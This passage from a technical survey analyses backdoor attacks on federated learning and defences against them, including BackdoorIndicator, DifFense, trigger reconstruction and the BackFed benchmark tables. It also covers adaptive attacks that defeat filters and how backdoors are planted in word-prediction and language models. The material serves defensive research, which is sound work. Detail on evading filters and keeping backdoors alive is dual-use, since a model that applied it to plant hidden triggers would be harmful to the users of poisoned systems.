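They also prove that, under what they call mild assumptions, the global model ends up close to the one training would have produced without an attack. But a model can be close to the clean one and still contain a backdoor, as Wang and colleagues proved for some simple networks.

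### A harmless task as a test

Like the filter that Tan and colleagues combined with FLAME's noise, BackdoorIndicator plants false labels on unrelated images, so it doesn't need to reconstruct the trigger. *Coward* (2025), which proposes a rival method, explains that a second backdoor with the same target label tends to preserve the first. The server therefore rejects a returned model that still predicts the planted labels of one class too accurately, and takes that class to be the attacker's target.

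The test doesn't depend on what the trigger looks like, but it assumes that a model without a backdoor forgets the planted labels. *Coward* argues that this assumption is unreliable for unfamiliar images. Neural networks often assign such images to an arbitrary class with high confidence, and planting random labels can make this bias worse.

Suppose the server plants 800 images, 80 for each of ten classes, and an honest client's model happens to put nearly every unfamiliar image in class 3. The model will then get nearly all of the 80 images labelled 3 right, and the server will reject it. *Coward* is not a neutral source for this criticism, because it proposes a competing test that uses a collision between two backdoors instead of their coexistence. But the bias it describes is a well-known property of neural networks.

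### Comparing models on altered images

DifFense doesn't reconstruct the trigger either. Kim and colleagues look for images on which one group of models disagrees with the rest:

1. The server shows about 20 clean images to every local model and averages each model's predictions for each class of image.
2. It compresses these averages to two numbers per model and splits the models into two groups with k-means.
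3. It alters the images slightly in the direction that moves the centres of the groups apart, and repeats the process 20 times.
4. Each model in the larger group gets a score of twice that group's spread, and each model in the smaller group gets the distance between the two centres.
5. The server averages each model's scores over all classes and discards models whose score is unusually far from the median.

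DifFense is one of the few methods here tested on natural features. The malicious clients labelled green cars, cars with racing stripes and cars in front of striped walls as aeroplanes. One to three of the 50 clients were malicious, and the server drew ten clients per round. After the model had reached 85% accuracy, the highest attack success rate in any round was 10.5–15.5% with DifFense, compared with about 100% with no defence, 35–99% with Multi-Krum and 46–97% with the median.

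DifFense reportedly missed no malicious updates, so the remaining 10% to 15% should be ordinary mistakes. This is plausible because the test used variations of only 15 photographs.

The average attack success rates in the paper make the defence look stronger than the peak rates do. With one malicious client, the average was 0.4% with DifFense and 15% without a defence, but that client took part in only about one round in five, and the backdoor faded between those rounds. The averages also varied between experiments. Apparently the same setup gave 0.4% in one and 5.3% in another, which is above the 4% limit given in the abstract.

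The method's last step needed careful design. One standard outlier test missed every malicious client, and another discarded 23% of the honest ones. The version Kim and colleagues developed for DifFense discarded about 7%. The attack was also fairly conspicuous. A lone malicious client multiplied its update by ten, which probably made its model behave very differently from the others. A client that sends an unscaled update would be a harder test.

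### Triggers that a search can miss

Trigger reconstruction works best on a small patch that looks the same on every image, but a trigger can also be a faint pattern covering the whole image. On a 1,024-pixel CIFAR-10 image, the mask for a solid four-by-four-pixel patch adds up to 16, while the mask for a full-image pattern blended in at 10% strength adds up to about 102. If ordinary classes need masks of about 60, a defence that looks for unusually small masks would flag the patch but miss the faint pattern. The search may also settle on a smaller, ordinary feature instead of the real trigger.

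Zhang and colleagues tested only fixed patches. They left three other kinds of trigger for future work: those that imitate reflections, those that combine ordinary features and those that change an image's general appearance. Enlarging the patch made little difference on images of digits, where attack success stayed below 1% even at eight times the original size.

Yang and colleagues' generators have no penalty for large patterns, so in principle they could find a large, faint one. The closest they came to testing this was with a distributed attack, in which different clients train on different pieces of a trigger. On CIFAR-10, the defence lowered attack success from 97.6% to 2.3%. The pieces still formed one fixed pattern, so the result may not extend to triggers that vary from image to image.

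Natural features do vary in this way. To make a car green, a defender has to change different pixels in every photograph, which no single mask and pattern can do. Neither FLIP nor Yang and colleagues' method has been shown to work on such backdoors. DifFense did work on them in Kim and colleagues' test, probably because it only needs the models to disagree, not a copy of the trigger.

With edge-case inputs, there may be no trigger to reconstruct. The attacker adds nothing to a photograph of a Southwest Airlines plane, and a change that makes the model classify ordinary pictures of birds as trucks need not have any connection with that photograph. Zhang, Yang and Kim and their colleagues did not test these attacks. The best evidence comes from a fairly mild test by Tan and colleagues, in which a planted task combined with noise kept the success rate of edge-case attacks below 10%.

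### Data, time and privacy

These defences differ in the data and computing time they need. In Kim and colleagues' test, DifFense caught every malicious client using 20 clean images from a single class, but it also discarded about 9% of honest updates. A planted task needs only unrelated images, which are easy to obtain. Yang and colleagues' defence needs no images, but training its generators took 3.9 seconds per round on CIFAR-100, compared with 1.1 seconds for FLAME and 1.3 seconds for one client's normal training. Halving the generators' training raised attack success from 0.6% to 3.9%.

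Synthetic images from outside the system can already contain a backdoor. In *Securing Federated Learning against Backdoor Threats with Foundation Model Integration*, Bi and Li (2024) describe attackers who exploit a foundation model, a large general-purpose model, so that it generates such images. If the server uses these images while combining the clients' models, it plants the backdoor in the global model and then sends that model to every client. Yang and colleagues avoid this risk because they train their generators from scratch on the two global models.

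Gai, Wang and colleagues also use a pretrained model in CLIP-Fed, a 2025 defence. They object that most existing methods need either similar data on all clients or a clean dataset on the server. CLIP-Fed instead aligns the global model with CLIP, a public model that links images and text, so the server has to trust CLIP.

Privacy is a bigger obstacle for the methods that run on the server. DifFense, BackdoorIndicator and Yang and colleagues' method all test each client's model separately, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents. Kim and colleagues suggest that DifFense could work with encrypted models because the server only collects predictions. But the server also has to alter the images, based on how each prediction changes with each pixel. Calculating that normally requires the model's parameters. Estimating it from predictions alone would take thousands of queries per image and model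 at every step, because a CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 numbers.

Generating images from what a model has just learned could also reveal something about clients' data. In a face-recognition model, for example, a class may be one person. Zhang and colleagues warn that inspecting individual models can leak private information, which is one reason FLIP leaves the search to clients. FLIP's server needs only the average, so it should work with secure aggregation.

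In the 2026 paper *Fend for Yourself!*, Zhu, Mao and colleagues also have honest clients protect themselves. Their method, GBHinder, is for models trained on graphs, such as networks of connected users. Each honest client downloads the global model, then cleans it using trusted knowledge from earlier rounds. The researchers argue that defences that rely on a trusted server conflict with modern privacy technology. GBHinder's protection depends on the earlier knowledge being clean, much as Yang and colleagues assume that the previous global model is clean.

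### Text and language models

Zhang, Yang, Kim and their colleagues ran all these experiments on images, and trigger reconstruction is harder for text. An optimiser can brighten a pixel slightly and check whether the model's answer moves in the right direction, but it can't change a word slightly. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, there are 125 trillion possible three-word triggers, too many to try one by one. The optimiser could instead adjust the lists of numbers that represent words inside the model, but the results might not match any real words.

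Word prediction also has many more possible targets. Neural Cleanse runs one search per class, which is practical for ten digits, but a word-prediction model has as many classes as its vocabulary has words. In Naseri and colleagues' Reddit experiments, the trigger was the beginning of an ordinary sentence about London. Even if a search found it, the defender would have to distinguish it from the many phrases that naturally have a predictable next word.

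Searching for the trigger is also harder when clients jointly fine-tune a language model to write whole answers. The attacker may want the model to express a certain opinion or make a certain kind of mistake, which it can do in many ways. The defender then has no single class c to put into the formula and has to guess what the attacker wants before searching for the trigger.

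## How do these defences hold up in common benchmarks and against attackers who know them?

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own defence or attack. They chose the data, the attacker and the settings, and often had to reimplement rival methods. A benchmark reduces the effect of these choices by running many attacks and defences under the same conditions. But it usually includes only existing attacks, so a defence that does well in a benchmark may still fail against an attacker who studies the defence first.

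### Why published results disagree

Dao and colleagues built their benchmark, BackFed, because published tests differ in almost every important setting. Researchers usually simulate non-iid data by dividing each class unevenly among the clients, and a smaller value of the parameter α makes the division more uneven. The tests of BackdoorIndicator used α = 0.2, while Wang and colleagues used 0.5 and Bagdasaryan and colleagues used 0.9.

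Experiments also differ in when the attacker takes part. Some researchers let the attacker join a single round with a greatly enlarged update. Others include a malicious client at fixed intervals, or put all the malicious clients into every round for a while. Some also give all malicious clients the same training data, which can make a backdoor last longer because their updates point in similar directions.

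Dao and colleagues also found errors in published code. Most attacks added the trigger after rescaling the image for the model, although a real attacker can only change the original image. The code for A3FL, an attack that optimises a small patch against the current model, allowed pixel values that no real image could produce. When they corrected this, the attack became much less effective. The code for another attack, 3DFed, implemented the DeepSight filter incorrectly, so the filter detected fewer malicious updates than it should have.

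A badly designed comparison can mislead even when the code is correct. The paper that introduced the best-known split-trigger attack compared four clients, each training on one piece of the trigger, with a single client that used the whole trigger, and reported that splitting made the backdoor stronger. Lian and colleagues point out that this comparison also quadrupled the number of attackers. In 875 paired training runs, they found that adding attackers raised attack success by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, while splitting the trigger among the same number of attackers changed it by −16.5 to +18.5 points. None of the 19 studies of coordinated attacks that they reviewed had tested splitting with the number of attackers held constant.

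### The BackFed tests

BackFed includes 14 attacks and 17 defences. Its datasets are CIFAR-10, MNIST, the handwriting dataset FEMNIST, tweets and Reddit comments. The models are small enough for client devices and range from a simple image network to ALBERT, a compact language model. The main defence tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and LeNet on FEMNIST. The CIFAR-10 tests used α = 0.5 and 10 of 100 clients in each round, and the FEMNIST tests used 30 of 3,550 writers in each round.

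The attacker controlled 10% of all clients and began attacking only after the model had converged. The server drew clients at random for 300 rounds, and any malicious client it drew poisoned 20 of the 64 examples in each training batch. Before the attack, Dao and colleagues trained the model for some time with the defence on, because a defence can change how a model learns.

The table shows attack success on CIFAR-10 in percent, averaged over the last 30 rounds of the attack. IBA trains a separate network to generate triggers. The trimmed mean discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter before averaging. Multi-Krum was given the true number of malicious updates in each round.

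| Defence | Fixed patch | Split patch | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100 |
| Clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100 | 100 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100 |
| Robust learning rate | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 |
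| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100 |
| DeepSight | 68.2 | 24.3 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6 | 2.1 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 100 |

No defence worked against all five attacks, and several did worse than plain averaging against an ordinary fixed patch. The settings may partly explain why those defences did worse. Dao and colleagues set the server learning rate to 0.1, but only for defences that use one. In a separate test, they found that a higher rate makes a backdoor stronger during the attack but also makes it fade sooner afterwards. The median, the trimmed mean and FoolsGold show this pattern. After the attack ended, the patch still worked more than half the time for 263 rounds with plain averaging, but for only 6 to 30 rounds with these three defences.

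The attacks also did worse than their inventors had claimed. The split patch was weaker than the whole patch on CIFAR-10, and on FEMNIST it succeeded only 0.2% of the time, compared with 65.2% for the whole patch. Dao and colleagues attribute this to selecting clients at random, whereas the original experiments put all the malicious clients into the same rounds. A3FL was also less effective on FEMNIST, where it succeeded about 60% of the time without a defence.

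Some of the results reversed when the malicious clients took part in only one round and enlarged their updates. Clipping then lowered attack success on CIFAR-10 from 99.4% to 0%, and the trimmed mean lowered it to 0.8%, though neither had much effect against the fixed patch in the longer attack. With Krum, attack success rose from 5.1% in the longer attack to 75.8% in the single round. Dao and colleagues explain that the enlarged updates were far from the honest ones but close to each other, and Krum selects updates that are close to others.

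The results also depend on whether attack success is measured as an average or at its peak. With the robust learning rate, the fixed patch succeeded 11.3% of the time on average over the last 30 rounds, but its success rate reached 100% at some point during training. A server that released the model at that point would have released a fully working backdoor.

### What the filters removed

BackFed reports each filter's recall (the share of malicious updates it rejects) and precision (the share of rejected updates that are malicious), but only for rounds with at least one malicious client. Counting the possible draws of clients gives an expected share of about 15% malicious updates in such rounds. A filter that rejected every update would therefore have a recall of 100% and a precision of about 15%.

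Against four of the five attacks, BackdoorIndicator must have rejected nearly every client, because its recall was between 93% and 100% and its precision between 12.9% and 13.7%. Dao and colleagues also report a false-alarm rate of 99.1% for rounds without malicious clients. The low success rates of three of these attacks are therefore weak evidence that BackdoorIndicator can recognise backdoors. *Coward* had warned that this kind of test would reject honest models.

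The exception was the fixed patch, where BackdoorIndicator still rejected most updates but accepted a third of the malicious ones. Most of the few updates it accepted were probably malicious, which would explain why the attack worked better than it did against plain averaging.

FLAME's filter had a recall of 11.5% and a precision of 4.1% against the fixed patch. These figures imply that it rejected about four of the ten updates in a typical round, nearly all of them honest, so the malicious share of the remaining updates rose from about 15% to a little over 20%. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLAME had reduced attack success to 0%, but against a different attack and with 100 clients per round. Dao and colleagues' paper doesn't state FLAME's noise level, leaving it to their published code, so it's unclear how much adding noise, FLAME's last step, could have helped.

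The same filters ranked differently on FEMNIST. DeepSight's recall against the fixed patch was 94%, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10. Multi-Krum's recall fell from 83% on CIFAR-10 to 26% on FEMNIST, even though it was given the number of updates to reject. Against edge-case inputs, Multi-Krum caught 2% of malicious updates.

IBA's perfect score probably measures more than a planted backdoor. BackdoorIndicator rejected almost every update, so the global model could hardly have changed, yet IBA's triggers always worked. The attacker could keep improving the triggers to exploit ordinary weaknesses in an almost fixed model.

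Dao and colleagues discuss weak differential privacy and FLIP but report no results for either. They do report results for clipping, but weak differential privacy also adds noise. Lian and colleagues separately tested trigger reconstruction by using Neural Cleanse to repair backdoored models. When the pieces of a split trigger were far apart in the image, the attack success rate after repair was 23 percentage points higher than for a model trained on the whole trigger. This fits the concern that trigger reconstruction works best when the trigger is one small patch.

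BackFed also provides little evidence on how well defences work for text. In its tests on tweets and Reddit comments, which used no defence, an attack with enlarged updates succeeded more than 95% of the time, and the backdoor lasted for 200 rounds after the attack ended.

### Accuracy without an attack

In BackFed, Dao and colleagues also trained models from scratch with each defence and no attacker. Plain averaging reached 74.8% accuracy and clipping 73.3%. The trimmed mean reached 70.8%, Krum 68.2% and the median 54.1%. The robust learning rate, which had the best results against edge-case inputs, reached only 27.9%, and FoolsGold reached 10.2%. (The paper lists these figures with its FEMNIST results, but they fit CIFAR-10 better, since 10.2% is about what random guessing gives with ten classes.)

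The attack results don't include accuracy, so they can't show whether a defence that stopped a backdoor also damaged the model. This is a particular concern for the robust learning rate, which reverses a parameter's change when clients disagree, as clients with non-iid data often do.

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) made a similar comparison on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients. The median reduced accuracy by only 2.4 points compared with plain averaging, while Krum reduced it by almost 40. In BackFed, the median reduced accuracy by about 21 points and Krum by about 7. Clipping barely reduced accuracy in either study. Someone choosing a defence therefore has to measure its effect on accuracy on data similar to their own, because a published figure may not carry over.

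### An attacker who adapts

The attacker in BackFed doesn't know which defence the server uses. An earlier case study, *On the Vulnerability of Backdoor Defenses for Federated Learning* (Fang and Chen, 2023), examined model repair, robust aggregation and certified defences. Its attack changed only a small part of the model and fitted the trigger to it, which undermined the assumption that a backdoor must leave a large trace in the update.

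Fenaux and colleagues turned the idea of large and small traces into a general argument. They describe an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one:

deviation = ‖average honest update − average malicious update‖,

where both averages are expected values over the clients' data. They then make two main claims.

1. Filters and robust aggregation work better as the deviation grows. A malicious update far from the honest majority is easier to recognise, and a rule that limits each update's influence takes more away from an extreme one.
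2. Removal methods, such as fine-tuning on clean data, work better as the deviation shrinks. A strongly planted backdoor needs more fine-tuning, and too much of it makes the model forget what it learned from the clients.

Each kind of defence has a threshold. Suppose a filter stops every attack with a deviation above 5, and fine-tuning removes every backdoor with a deviation below 3. If the server uses only the filter, an attack with a deviation of 2 can succeed. If it uses only fine-tuning, an attack with a deviation of 6 can succeed. If it uses both, only deviations between 3 and 5 can work. If fine-tuning removed backdoors with deviations up to 6, no attack would work. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences overlap in this way.

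They call the claims propositions and corollaries but argue for them in prose, without formal proofs. The conjecture rests on experiments.

The first claim, that every filter or robust aggregation rule removes a backdoor once the deviation is large enough, is too general. FoolsGold compares only the directions of updates, so a lone attacker with an unusual direction can send an update of any length and keep its full weight. In BackFed's test with enlarged updates, attack success with FoolsGold was 100% on both image datasets. Krum's failure on CIFAR-10 in the same test is less clear evidence against the claim, because the argument for it assumes that malicious clients are a minority in the round, and Dao and colleagues don't say how many took part.

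A single number also doesn't show which parameters an update affects. Two malicious updates can be equally far from the honest average, but one may affect parameters that fine-tuning on clean data changes quickly, while the other affects parameters that it barely changes. The thresholds therefore depend on the attack as well as the defence.

### Tests with full information

Fenaux and colleagues gave their attacker the server's algorithm, its settings and every honest update in the round. They designed attacks on 13 defences and state that no more than four malicious clients out of 20 are needed to break any of them. They ran the attacks on only seven of the defences, but expect the other six to fail for the same reasons.

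They then added fine-tuning to six of these seven defences. The seventh was fine-tuning itself, which one malicious client had defeated. The tests used ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with up to eight malicious clients. Multi-Metrics is a filter that combines three distance measures. The median of means averages updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages. In the table, "broken at" is the smallest number of malicious clients that defeated the defence. The last column gives attack success and accuracy in percent at that number, or with eight malicious clients if the defence held.

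| Defence | Broken at, alone | Broken at, with fine-tuning | Attack success / accuracy with fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | not broken | 13.7 / 74.9 |
| Krum | 1 | not broken | 26.9 / 76.0 |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | not broken | 35.5 / 79.6 |
| Clipping | 1 | 4 | 67.9 / 83.5 |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7 / 79.1 |
| Median of means, repeated | 2 | 2 | 94.3 / 81.2 |

An attacker who knows the defence can do far better against Krum. Here, a single malicious client out of 20 reached a 97.3% backdoor success rate by sending the most harmful update that Krum would still select. In BackFed, Krum held the fixed-patch backdoor to 5.1% on the same kind of model.

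The three successful combinations are the strongest evidence for the theory, and they also worked on digits and on non-iid CIFAR-10 data. The other three also paired robust aggregation with fine-tuning, but they failed. With the median of means, fine-tuning didn't even raise the number of malicious clients needed for the attack to succeed. The theory can explain these failures afterwards by the gap that remained, but it doesn't predict which pairs will leave a gap.

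A defence counted as "not broken" can still fail on many triggered inputs. Fenaux and colleagues use 50% attack success as the limit in one of their analyses, and all their results are consistent with that limit. With Multi-Metrics, which counts as not broken, more than a third of triggered images still got the attacker's answer. That would be a serious failure in a malware detector or a system that reads road signs.

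Another reason for caution is that they tested the combinations of filtering and fine-tuning with attacks they had designed for the filters. They argue that the best attack on a filter must also be the best attack on that filter plus fine-tuning, because both require the largest deviation the filter allows. But if the direction of the deviation also matters, an attacker could accept a smaller deviation to get a backdoor that fine-tuning removes less easily. An attack designed against both steps would test this.

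The effect of fine-tuning on accuracy depended on the filter. With eight malicious clients, fine-tuning lowered accuracy from 80.1% to 74.9% for FLAME and from 79.9% to 76.0% for Krum, but raised it by one percentage point for Multi-Metrics. Using more clean images than the 2,000 in the main experiments helped little. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that a server could get clean images from public sources or volunteers.

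Fine-tuning needs only the finished global model, so it works with ordinary secure aggregation. None of the three successful filters works with it. Clipping is easier to enforce when updates are kept secret, but four malicious clients broke the combination that used it.

Real attackers are unlikely to see every honest update, so a defence that fails against an attacker who does might still stop them. So far, the evidence for the combined defences comes only from image experiments by the group that proposed them.

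### How many malicious clients are realistic?

Eight malicious clients out of 20 is 40%, and BackFed assumes that 10% of clients are malicious. Shejwalkar and colleagues, some of whom work at Google, argue that such shares are unrealistic for a large network of phones. An app such as Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with a quarter of them would control 250 million devices.

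Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could poison the data on at most about 0.1% of clients. They put the share at 0.01% or less for manipulating updates, because that requires breaking into the device. Earlier studies of attacks on overall accuracy had assumed 20% to 50%. Even 0.01% of a billion phones is 100,000, and at the paper's price of about $25 each, the hardware alone would cost $2.5 million. The attacker would also have to escape detection and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that an attacker with that much access would make more money by stealing passwords or committing bank fraud. An insider at the app's developer could reach a larger share of clients, but would probably control the server as well.

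With these shares, the tested attacks lowered accuracy by about one percentage point or less when the server used clipping, Multi-Krum or the trimmed mean. Clipping did as well as the more complex rules and needs much less computation. Krum-style rules compare every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

The estimates of how many devices an attacker could control also apply to backdoors, because breaking into a phone is equally hard whatever the attacker does next. They hold only if the operator keeps out fake accounts, since otherwise an attacker could register thousands of clients without controlling thousands of phones.

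Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only attacks meant to make the model worse in general, so their results on accuracy don't carry over as easily to backdoors. Every honest client works against a general attack, but few or none may work against a backdoor on rare inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues made their word-prediction backdoor work half the time with 8 clients, exactly 0.01% of the total. With poisoned data alone, they needed 400 clients, or 0.5%, which is above the realistic range.

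That test did not limit the length of updates. If updates are clipped to length S and an average of 0.01% per round are malicious, an attacker who pushes in the same direction for 1,000 rounds can shift the model by at most 0.1S. BackFed's attacker, with 10% of clients, could shift it by 30S in 300 rounds. Failure in BackFed is therefore weak evidence about whether clipping would protect a network of millions of phones.

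The small shift also doesn't prove that such a network is safe, because a backdoor may need to move the model very little. Wang and colleagues planted one despite clipping, with one malicious client in every tenth round. With 30 clients per round, that would be one update in 300, or about 0.3%. This is far below the share of manipulated updates in most benchmarks but about 30 times the realistic 0.01%. None of these studies tested edge-case backdoors with clipping at 0.01%.

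Percentages this low are impossible in a small group of organisations, where one dishonest hospital among 20 is already 5% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such groups because contracts bind the participants and professionals maintain their systems. Even if attacks are unlikely, these safeguards don't protect the shared model once one of the 20 is breached. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests, a single malicious client among 20 defeated clipping, Krum or fine-tuning when each was used alone.
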